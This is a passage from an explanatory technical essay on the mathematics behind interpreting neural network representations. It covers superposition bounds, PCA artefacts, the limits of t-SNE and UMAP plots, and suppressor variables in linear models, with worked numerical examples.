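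Structured data can violate the theorem's condition, and then the theorem does not apply. Beyer and colleagues generated points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far stayed about the same as in two dimensions. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them, the points in that cluster are also clearly closer to the query than the rest. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán proved a converse of the theorem to establish when nearest neighbors remain meaningful in high dimensions.

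Nearest neighbors can even be correct when the distances are almost equal. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, treat each data point as a true position plus independent noise in every coordinate, and ask how often the noise changes which of two points is closer to a third. Suppose y has the same true position as x, and z is at a squared distance D² from both. For normally distributed noise of variance 1, their formula gives the probability that y still looks closer as approximately

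Φ(D² / √(12d + 8D²))

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. Take d = 4,096 and D² = 600. Noise alone adds about 8,192 to each squared distance, so y appears about 90.5 away from x and z about 93.8 away. The difference is under 4%, yet y looks closer more than 99% of the time. With D² = 100, this falls to about 67%. In general, neighbors become reliable if the gap between the true squared distances grows faster than √d, and essentially random if it grows more slowly.

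The proofs about random points apply to points without structure. A trained network's representations presumably have a good deal of structure, so the proofs don't establish that distances between them are meaningless.

### Three features in two dimensions

Interference is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out exactly. Put three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

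feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. Any two of them overlap by −0.5. If every active feature has strength 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Representation | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

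With one feature active, the linear readings of the other two are −0.5 instead of 0, and a ReLU removes the error. With two active at full strength, interference between them halves both readings. A ReLU can't correct this because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. A reading of 0.5 for feature 1 is therefore ambiguous, since feature 1 alone at strength 0.5 gives the same number. With all three active at equal strength, the representation is the same as with none active, so no method can recover them.

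Even when two features are active, subtracting the smallest of the three linear readings from each reading and multiplying the results by 2/3 recovers the strengths of all three features. For features 1 and 2, this turns readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The method works whenever no strength is negative and at least one feature is inactive. But it is nonlinear, because it requires finding the smallest of several numbers.

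The ReLU helps here because every overlap is negative, so an inactive feature never has a readout above zero before the ReLU is applied. But in d dimensions, at most d + 1 directions can all have negative overlaps with one another, or three in a plane and 4,097 in 4,096 dimensions. If a network stores more than d + 1 features, at least one pair must have zero or positive overlap.

### Storing a feature and reading it

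Garg and colleagues distinguish linear storage from linear reading and show that they lead to different limits. People often treat the two as the same thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made superposition a central idea in research on language models, describes linear representations as making features "linearly accessible", so that a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step.

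Let m be the number of features, k the largest number that are active on any one input, and d the number of dimensions. Let zi be the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, with zi = 0 when the feature is inactive. The definitions are:

- **Linear representation.** Each feature has a direction ai, and the representation is the sum z1a1 + z2a2 + … + zmam.
- **Linear accessibility.** Each feature also has a direction bi such that multiplying the representation by bi, coordinate by coordinate, and adding gives zi with an error below ε. This must hold for every input with at most k active features.

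Linear representation restricts how the network stores features, and linear accessibility restricts how a person or the next layer can read them. The three features in the plane are represented linearly, but when two are active, we can recover them exactly only with a nonlinear rule.

If any method of reading is allowed, the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Work by Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others in 2006 implies that

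d = O(k log(m/k))

dimensions are enough to recover every strength exactly. The O means "at most some constant times". The method considers every list of strengths that could have produced the representation, and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the plane, if strengths can't be negative, this gives the same answers as subtracting the smallest reading.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs more dimensions. They show that

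d = O(k² log m)

dimensions are enough, and that any arrangement needs at least some constant times

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

where both constants depend on ε. The lower bound also requires that ε not be too small for the given k and m. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading and roughly quadruples those needed for linear reading. Both bounds still allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so demanding linear access limits superposition without ruling it out.

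### Why the number of active features is squared

The upper bound follows from the random vectors described above. In the worst case, k active features all shift a reading in the same direction, so each overlap has to be below ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The log m factor comes from bounding the overlap of every pair of features at once.

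The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible choice of directions, including choices where ai and bi differ. Garg and colleagues put the overlap of each bi with each aj in a table with m rows and m columns. Since all the vectors have d coordinates, the rank of this table, a measure of how many independent rows it has, is at most d. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each feature has to read correctly when it alone is active.
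2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, then any group of about m/(4k) features must contain a pair that overlaps by more than ε/k.
3. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be a great many of these pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, makes the count precise. At least one bi must overlap by more than ε/k with 2k other features.
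4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, feature i is absent but reads above ε, or below −ε.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant to each reading and then applying a ReLU does not improve the k² bound when features are either present or absent and k is less than √m. Neither operation can reverse the order of two readings, so if an input without a feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no later threshold can correctly separate the two. The k² bound therefore applies to a single unit in the next layer. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer reader could gain.

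### Worst cases and typical cases

The k² bound requires one set of directions to work for every combination of k active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. Choose the active features first, then draw all m directions at random. Without noise, the probability that any of the m readings is wrong by ε or more is at most

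2m·e^(−dε²/(2k))

so a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough. The square disappears because the contributions rarely line up. Their total grows like √k instead of k, as in the difference between 0.07 and 0.31 above.

The gap is large in practice. With a million features, 20 of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5 per reading, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions for a 99% chance that all the readings are within the allowed error. The random construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 103,000 dimensions for a 99% chance that this holds for every combination of active features. The lower bound does not specify its constant, so a better arrangement might need fewer.

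Vompa's formula averages over random arrangements of directions, but a trained network has only one arrangement. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula implies that, on average, at most about one in 66,000 combinations of 20 features fails. That is reassuring for a typical input. But there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so the formula still allows about 6 × 10⁹⁶ combinations that fail. The worst-case bound seems more relevant if someone deliberately searches for inputs that mislead a reading.

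Most of the possible errors are false alarms, because only the 20 active features can read too low and be missed, while any of the 999,980 inactive ones can read too high and be mistaken for active.

Vompa tested the theory in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 total features and up to 512 dimensions. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached the rate predicted by treating the interference as normally distributed. But the simulations used random directions and chose the active features at random, so they test the mathematics more than its relevance to language models, which Vompa calls speculative. Features that often occur together, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions. This overlap can make readings of a feature more accurate in ordinary text but less accurate for unusual combinations such as Christmas in July.

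### The direction that writes a feature and the direction that reads it

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between ai and bi with two features, "cat" and "happy". Here is a version with numbers. Suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Someone who looks for cats along the direction that writes "cat" will get 0.6 from a happy text with no cat in it. The right directions for reading are

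cat: (1, −0.75)
happy: (0, 1.25)

The first reading direction gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy", and the second gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both readings are perfect, even though the directions that write the features are far from perpendicular. A reading direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that write the *other* features.

The same distinction matters when changing what a network represents, because a direction that detects a feature accurately can be the wrong one for inserting it. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94.

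A feature's writing and reading directions can be almost unrelated. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. They add a large multiple of one shared vector to get the writing directions, and the same multiple of another shared vector to get the reading directions. If the multiple is 3, each feature's writing and reading directions overlap by only about 0.1, while the writing directions of any two features overlap by about 0.9. Someone who compared only the writing directions would conclude that the features are nearly the same, even though each can be read separately.

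With a multiple of 3, this extreme arrangement requires 256 times as many dimensions in Garg and colleagues' construction, and the vectors are about 3.2 times as long. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length at most 1 and the error is small, a feature's writing and reading directions must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. How far the two directions differ in a real network therefore has to be measured. The distinction also matters for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find feature directions and have separate weights for reading and writing.

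### What a single unit or direction can reveal

Each unit's output is one coordinate of the representation. In the plane, the second coordinate is 0.87 when only feature 2 is active, −0.87 when only feature 3 is active, and 0 when only feature 1 is active. Someone inspecting that unit would find that it responds to features 2 and 3 in opposite ways and ignores feature 1. Its output is 0 when features 2 and 3 are both active, the same as when no feature is active.

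With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each feature contributes about 1/64 of its strength to every unit. If 20 features are active at strength 1, a typical unit has a value of about 0.07, whichever features they are. Inspecting units one by one would therefore show almost nothing, even if every feature has a direction that reads it accurately. The proofs hold equally well if we rotate all the directions together, so they give no reason to expect that features in trained networks will or won't line up with units. Activation functions might favor alignment because they act on each unit separately.

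Inspecting directions is more promising, but someone has to find them first. The bounds guarantee that suitable directions exist but don't show how to identify them in a network whose features are unknown. Linear models don't have this problem because each input has its own coordinate, and we know in advance what it stands for.

Superposition on this scale depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the features are active at once. With a million features and a tolerated error of 0.5, the random construction by Garg and colleagues needs more dimensions than there are features once about 68 features can be active together, so it would be simpler to give each feature its own dimension. Under Vompa's formula, a typical combination can include several thousand active features before this happens. The proofs take k, the number of features active together, as given, and its value for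 a language model depends partly on what one counts as a feature.

The proofs also assume linear storage, but a network might store some information in another way. Vompa gives the example of a list that records which k features are active and how strong each one is. The list takes only on the order of k numbers, but a small error in the part that identifies a feature can turn it into a completely different feature. In a sum of directions, a small error changes each reading only slightly. This robustness is a reason to expect linear storage, but it doesn't prove that networks use it.

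Even if both assumptions hold, a linear reading describes only the step from the representation to the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Someone who can perfectly read "this text is a question" from a hidden layer still doesn't know how the earlier layers computed that from the words.

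## Proofs about plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions

Someone who doesn't know which features a network stores often starts by plotting its representations. This requires dimensionality reduction, which replaces each point with one that has far fewer coordinates, usually two. The most common methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Each preserves some properties of the data and loses others, and mathematicians have proved many results about which properties are preserved.

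### What PCA keeps

Principal component analysis, or PCA, works as follows:

1. Subtract the average point from every point, so that the data are centered on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the data have the most variance, meaning the largest average squared distance from the center. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions perpendicular to the first, find the one with the most variance. This is the second component, and further components follow in the same way.
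4. Plot each point's coordinates along the first two components.

In practice, a program finds all the components at once by computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together.

PCA keeps at least as much of the variance as any other linear projection onto the same number of dimensions, and it allows the original points to be reconstructed with the smallest squared error. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) include this guarantee in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. The two properties are equivalent because, by Pythagoras's theorem, a point's squared distance from the center is the squared length that the projection keeps plus the squared error. That distance doesn't depend on the projection, so keeping the most variance also minimizes the error.

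Even the best linear projection can represent the data poorly. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into lists of 768 numbers. The first two principal components accounted for 6.6% of the variance.

### Variance is not importance

A plot can also show nearly all of the variance and still leave out what determines the network's output. Suppose a representation is (10a, 0.1b), where a and b are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01, so the first principal component holds 100/100.01 of the total, or 99.99%. Suppose also that the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and outputs the result, which is b. A plot of the first component shows two clusters of points, at 10 and −10. In each cluster, half the inputs have output 1 and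 half have output −1, because the output depends only on the second coordinate, which holds the remaining 0.01% of the variance.

This network is not unusual, because a layer can store a feature at a small scale and the next layer's weights can enlarge it. A two-dimensional plot fails in the same way if the representation has two large coordinates that do not affect the output. PCA's guarantee limits the error in the representation, but later layers can turn a tiny error there into a large error in the output.

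### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA can also draw patterns that look like structure and aren't. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that starts at zero and takes one random step after another, each independent of the last. Suppose the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. They prove that, for a long walk, the point's coordinate along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

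cos(πkt/n)

and that component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. If we plot one against the other, the walk traces a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. In a test with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the formula.

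Random steps in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and here they also have nearly the same length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, whichever way those steps went. All such walks therefore have almost the same shape, which the cosines describe, so their plots always show the same curve. The proof assumes that the steps average to zero and that their randomness covers many more directions than there are steps.

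The result matters because researchers had used PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training and noticed that two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances of the components for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, resemble those of a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. So finding most of the variance in two components is not, on its own, evidence that training follows a simple path.

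Data other than random walks can also produce such curves. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe "phantom oscillations", which are waves that PCA produces from data that don't oscillate. Noise, smooth change over time or space, and small shifts between one observation and the next can each cause them. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, draw a general lesson for neuroscience, where PCA is also popular, that a description that feels simple and intuitive can be wrong.

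Kitouni and colleagues had good reason to worry, because their own plots showed a spiral. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learned a list of numbers for each proton or neutron count. When they applied PCA to these lists, the points formed a helix in order of the count.

To check whether the plotted components mattered, they kept only the first few, set the rest to zero, undid the projection and passed the result through the rest of the network. Keeping a fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. The same check would show that the (10a, 0.1b) plot is misleading, because keeping only the first component makes the output 0 for every input.

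This check shows that a network uses certain directions, but a curve drawn along them could still be an artefact, so Kitouni and colleagues also changed the helix itself. Stretching it shifted the predictions by a constant, much like one term of the standard physics formula for binding energy. They also note that the components separate even from odd proton numbers, which smooth phantom waves would not do. Here a PCA plot seems to have revealed part of the computation, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the experiments on the network.

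### Why the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not rescue flat plots

A famous theorem appears to promise something better than PCA. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any n points, in any number of dimensions, have a linear map into

O(log n / ε²)

dimensions that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is an allowed error between 0 and 1. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. The usual proof projects the points onto random directions and adds up a tiny risk of failure over all pairs, much like the count of nearly perpendicular directions in superposition.

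Two dimensions are nowhere near enough, however. One standard version of the proof asks for

4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions. For 10,000 points, that is about 7,900 dimensions if the squared distances may be off by 10%, and about 440 if they may be off by 50%. A cleverer proof can't do much better in general. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, cite a 2017 result by Kasper Green Larsen and Jelani Nelson that nearly preserving all distances requires a number of dimensions that grows with log n.

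In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane at most three can. Suppose we take 10,000 equidistant points from a space with at least 9,999 dimensions and plot them in a plane, scaled so that the closest two are 1 apart. Discs of radius 1/2 around the plotted points can't overlap, and their total area is so large that some two points must be at least 49 apart. Any two-dimensional plot of these points therefore shows some distances at least 49 times as long as others, although the true distances are all equal.

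Li and Mossel (2026) prove a related result in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* for points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere. Any map that places these points inside a disc puts nearly every point very close to some point that is far from it in the data. This happens because, with n points in the disc, many distances between neighboring points must shrink roughly like 1/√n, while random points on the sphere stay well apart.

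### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, tries to preserve something less demanding than distances. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008. Call the data points x1 to xn and their positions in the plot y1 to yn. The algorithm is as follows:

1. **Turn distances into probabilities.** For each point i, the probability of picking j as its neighbor is

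   p(j|i) = exp(−|xi − xj|² / 2σi²) / Σ exp(−|xi − xk|² / 2σi²)

   where the sum covers every point k except i. The probability falls off quickly with distance, and σi sets how quickly.

2. **Choose each σi.** The user sets a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbors each point should have. If a point's probability is spread evenly over 30 others, its perplexity is 30. The program adjusts σi until the perplexity is right, so σi is larger where the data are sparse.

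3. **Make the table symmetric.** The similarity of i and j is

   p(i, j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

4. **Measure similarity in the plot.** This uses a curve with a heavier tail:

   q(i, j) = (1 + |yi − yj|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yk − yl|²)⁻¹

   where the sum covers all pairs of different points.

5. **Move the points in the plot** to reduce the mismatch between the two tables:

   Σ p(i, j) · log[p(i, j) / q(i, j)]

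In step 5, two points attract each other when p(i, j) is larger than q(i, j) and repel each other when it is smaller. Each term of the penalty has p(i, j) as a factor, so the penalty for drawing true neighbors far apart is high. In the first stage, called early exaggeration, the program multiplies the attraction by a constant, usually 12. The points then settle into an arrangement that no small move can improve. There are usually many such arrangements, so the program may not find the best one.

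UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) dates from 2018 and is similar. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, give its similarity in the plot as

q(i, j) = 1 / (1 + a·|yi − yj|^(2b))

where a is about 1.58 and b about 0.89 by default. UMAP doesn't divide by a sum over all pairs, so the similarities are not probabilities that add up to 1. It minimizes a different mismatch:

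−Σ [p(i, j) · log q(i, j) + (1 − p(i, j)) · log(1 − q(i, j))]

The first term of UMAP's loss pulls neighbors together, and the second pushes other points apart. To save time, UMAP applies the push only to a few randomly chosen points for each pair of neighbors. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's clusters look tighter than t-SNE's because its attraction is stronger.

### Well-separated clusters appear in the plot

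The theorems that support t-SNE concern clusters. An early one, in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (2017), is mainly about SNE, t-SNE's predecessor. If the data consist of well-separated clusters, the best SNE plot keeps them apart as well as a perfectly clustered plot would, up to a constant factor.

Later proofs deal with the steps of the algorithm. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analyze early exaggeration and show that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a size that depends on how well separated the data were. They argue informally that the shrunken clusters don't overlap. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves this for data whose clusters are roughly spherical and far enough apart, showing that every point ends up much closer to its own cluster than to the others.

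These results need conditions that ordinary use doesn't meet. In the 2018 proof, no cluster may be smaller than a tenth of the average size, and the exaggeration constant α must satisfy

k²√n · log n ≪ α ≪ n

for n points in k clusters, where ≪ means "much smaller than". Even if we read ≪ as just "smaller than", ten clusters require more than two million points before any α qualifies, and the usual value of 12 is always too low. The proof also stops at the end of early exaggeration. In their experiments, Li and Mossel found that the plot at that stage differed considerably from the final one.

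t-SNE often shows clusters clearly without meeting the conditions, so the theorems are probably too cautious about when it works. But it can also miss clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, cite well-clustered real data sets that t-SNE failed to separate even after reasonable tuning. Those data sets did not satisfy the separation conditions of the 2018 proof.

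### The same plot from much weaker clusters

None of these theorems justifies inferring clusters in the data from clusters in a plot. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can produce clusters that the data do not contain, and that its theory is still poorly understood. Bergam and colleagues prove that even when the clusters are real, a reader can't tell from the plot how far apart they are in the data.

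Their proof adds a constant C to every squared distance between two data points. This multiplies every exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σi²), which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator. The table of similarities therefore does not change, and step 5 uses nothing else about the data.

For example, suppose the data form two large clusters, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 991 to each squared distance changes these values to 992 and 1000.

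| | Original data | After adding 991 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 992 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 1,000 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 31.50 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 31.62 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |

t-SNE draws exactly the same plot for the original data and the new data. In the original data, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster, but in the new data they are only 0.4% farther apart. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, falls from 0.67 to 0.004, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. For each point, the score is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two.

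Points with these new distances exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own new dimension and moving it √(991/2), or about 22.3, along that dimension. Each point in a pair then adds 991/2 to the squared distance between them, so every squared distance grows by 991.

Bergam and colleagues show that for any data set with silhouette score s, and any ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another data set with silhouette score ε·s for which t-SNE has the same possible final plots. Because the theorem covers every arrangement in which the algorithm could settle, it is more relevant to the plots people publish than results about early exaggeration alone or about the single best plot.

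They demonstrated this on a well-known biological data set, with measurements of 2,638 single cells in 50 dimensions. They built an "impostor" data set by shrinking the differences between the squared distances and adding a constant. The impostor's clusters were far less separated, but its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The UMAP plot also looked similar overall, although the clusters changed position.

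An exact impostor can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions cannot contain an exact impostor of every set of a million representations. Adding independent noise to every coordinate can produce an approximate impostor, though, because in high dimensions the noise adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance. Many users also reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, so the added amounts no longer cancel exactly. Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with similar plots and very different separation after PCA.

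### Nearly equidistant data

Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't affect the plot either, because each σi grows or shrinks to match. Dividing the squared distances in the table by 1,000 gives 0.992 and 1, so the data are now within 1% of equidistant. Bergam and colleagues prove that the same method works for every data set and every margin of error, so any plot that t-SNE can produce from n points, it can also produce from n points as close to equidistant as one likes.

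Two almost identical data sets can therefore have completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most 1%, and obtained several very different plots. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so this doesn't show that ordinary noise would produce such plots. But unstructured points in high dimensions are nearly equidistant, so their plot can depend on very small differences in distance.

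Li and Mossel prove that when the points are exactly equidistant, t-SNE's mismatch is smallest if all the points land on the same spot. They also prove that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the plot with the smallest mismatch puts nearly all the points in a tiny disc, provided that every σi has the same fixed value instead of one chosen through the perplexity.

This seems to conflict with the theorems about clusters. Li and Mossel examined the conflict by removing a thin band around the sphere's equator, leaving two halves. The best plot should still be a tiny disc, but the earlier theorems suggest t-SNE should separate the halves. Their experiments mostly suggest that both happen. Zooming in on the disc shows the halves as separate clusters, but within each half most points lie close to points that were not near them in the data.

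### One added point, and outliers

A single extra point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but stayed visible in the PCA plot. The same happened with 5,000 points.

In high dimensions, the average of a set of points can be closer to every point than any other point is. If n points are all at squared distance 1 from each other, each one's squared distance from the average is just under 1/2. A point at the average is then the nearest neighbor of all the others and takes up similarity that would otherwise go to points in the same cluster.

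The proof covers only the extreme case in which the perplexity is 1, so each point has one neighbor. Bergam and colleagues compare a set of equidistant points with a set of two clusters, where squared distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them and the silhouette score is 0.42. When the average of each data set is added as a point, it becomes the only neighbor of every other point. The tables of similarities are then identical, so the two data sets can't be distinguished by their plots. The evidence for higher perplexities is experimental. A language model had turned 2,225 BBC news articles into lists of 1,024 numbers, and adding 220 carefully placed points halved the silhouette score of the plot. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but adding several changed the shape of its clusters.

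Extreme outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE hides them. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the rest of the data by the width of the rest or by 1, whichever is larger. They prove that for large data sets, this ratio is at most about 3.3 in any final t-SNE plot, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In practice, the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2.

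This happens because, in step 1, a point's neighbor probabilities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbor is a thousand times farther away than usual, so an outlier always has some attraction to the others. If the plot placed it far away, its similarities there would be close to zero, and the attraction would pull it back in. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. PCA is safer than t-SNE for finding unusual inputs in a network's representations.

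### A limit on every method

A better algorithm might avoid some of these faults, but Snoeck and colleagues prove a limit for every method that draws its points in a fixed small number of dimensions. They ignore distances and ask only whether a plot can keep neighbors close and other points farther away. The data become a graph, in which a line joins each pair of neighbors. A plot preserves the graph with tolerance α if there is some distance r such that

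- neighbors are less than r apart, and
- points that are not neighbors are at least α·r apart.

If α is 1, a reader can recover all the neighbors by checking which points are closer than r. If α is below 1, the two groups may partly overlap.

Even a small graph can be impossible to represent in the plane. Suppose a point has six neighbors, and no two of those six are neighbors of each other. With α = 1, all six must lie less than r from the center and at least r from one another. Any two of them form an angle of more than 60 degrees at the center, and six such angles don't fit into 360 degrees. Higher dimensions have room for many more such neighbors.

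Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost every graph on n points, the number of dimensions must be at least

(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

The bound holds even for spaces that don't obey ordinary geometry. The measure of dimension used for these spaces is based on how many balls of half the size it takes to cover a ball, and its value for the plane is 3. The bound grows with the number of points, n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all data sets. For ordinary geometry and α = 1, almost every graph needs far more dimensions, about n/15. That rules out a flat plot of about 50 points, and 10,000 points would need more than 660 dimensions.

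These figures are for graphs chosen at random from all possible graphs, in which a typical point is a neighbor of half the others. Nearest-neighbor graphs have far fewer lines. When every point has the same small number of neighbors, the number of dimensions required drops to between log n / log log n and log n, up to constants. With ten neighbors per point and α = 1, the formula rules out two dimensions only when there are more than roughly 50 million points. The true limit is probably much lower, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

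A network's representations are not random graphs either, and some structured graphs are easy to draw, such as a chain of points or a set of separate clusters in which all points are neighbors. Snoeck and colleagues also study random graphs with built-in clusters. If all the points in a cluster are neighbors, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the graph with α up to 1 depends on the number of clusters, not the number of points. If only some of them are neighbors, the number of points matters again. This is compatible with the theorems in t-SNE's favor, which guarantee that whole clusters will be visible but don't cover which points are next to each other inside them.

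### What survives when distances do not

Defenders of t-SNE and UMAP accept that the plots distort distances but say the methods were never meant to preserve them. De Bodt and colleagues, who include developers of UMAP, argue that these methods work well because they try to keep neighbors together regardless of the original distances between them. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and no two-dimensional plot can reproduce them. When applied to Wikipedia paragraphs, a method that aims to preserve all distances produced a fuzzy blob, while t-SNE and UMAP showed groups with recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

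They also measured the trade-off on four data sets, one of text and three from biology. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbors. PCA and the distance-preserving method had the highest correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot.

The reply partly answers the argument from the impostor data. Adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change their order, so every cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbors as in the original, and a plot meant to show neighbors is equally accurate for both. The calculation by Vandaele and colleagues also showed that nearest neighbors can be reliable when distances differ by only a few percent. Bergam and colleagues themselves say that ignoring an added constant may help filter out noise.

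The impostor in the worked example keeps the original coordinates and only adds new dimensions. If a unit in the next layer of a neural network could separate the two clusters before, it can still separate them just as well by giving the new dimensions a weight of zero. A silhouette score of 0.004 therefore doesn't mean that the network can't tell the clusters apart. The t-SNE plot may be a better guide than the score to whether a network could use a distinction.

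The reply doesn't justify drawing conclusions from the gaps between clusters, because t-SNE and UMAP can both make groups look more separate than they are. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of 3,450 human genomes from 26 populations, de Bodt and colleagues note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. The reply also doesn't guarantee that a plot shows the right neighbors, because two dimensions can't always preserve the order of the distances in the data.

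De Bodt and colleagues advise against interpreting the distance between two clusters or running any further analysis on the plotted coordinates. They recommend using a plot to suggest a hypothesis, then testing it independently. A researcher who sees two clusters in a plot of a network's representations can look for a direction in the full representation that separates them, then change the representation along that direction to see whether the output changes.

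## Tests on synthetic data where the right explanation is known

Explanations of models trained on real data are hard to check because usually nobody knows for certain which inputs are informative. With synthetic data, a researcher decides which inputs carry information about the target, trains a model, and checks whether the explanation picks out those inputs. Many popular explanation methods fail this test even when the model is linear.

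### A large coefficient on an uninformative input

Suppose one sensor on a patient's head records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another sensor records only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues use this example to argue against reading coefficients as evidence about the brain. The linear model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. Its coefficients, 1 and −1, are equal in size, yet x2 contains no signal. If s and d are independent, x2 alone does not help predict s. This makes x2 a suppressor variable, useful only for canceling noise.

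A suppressor can even have a larger coefficient than the informative feature. In another example from the same paper, x1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x2 averages 0 in both. The noise in x1 has variance 1.02, the noise in x2 has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Because the two noises tend to move in opposite directions, adding x2 to x1 cancels part of the noise. Adding 0.30/0.15 = 2 times x2 cancels the most, so the best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and almost 0 for x2 alone.

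These coefficients correctly describe how the model uses each input, but they don't show how each input is related to the target. In the data, x2 rises only when d rises, and then x1 rises by the same amount, so the output stays the same. More data would not change this, because −1 is the right coefficient for x2. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

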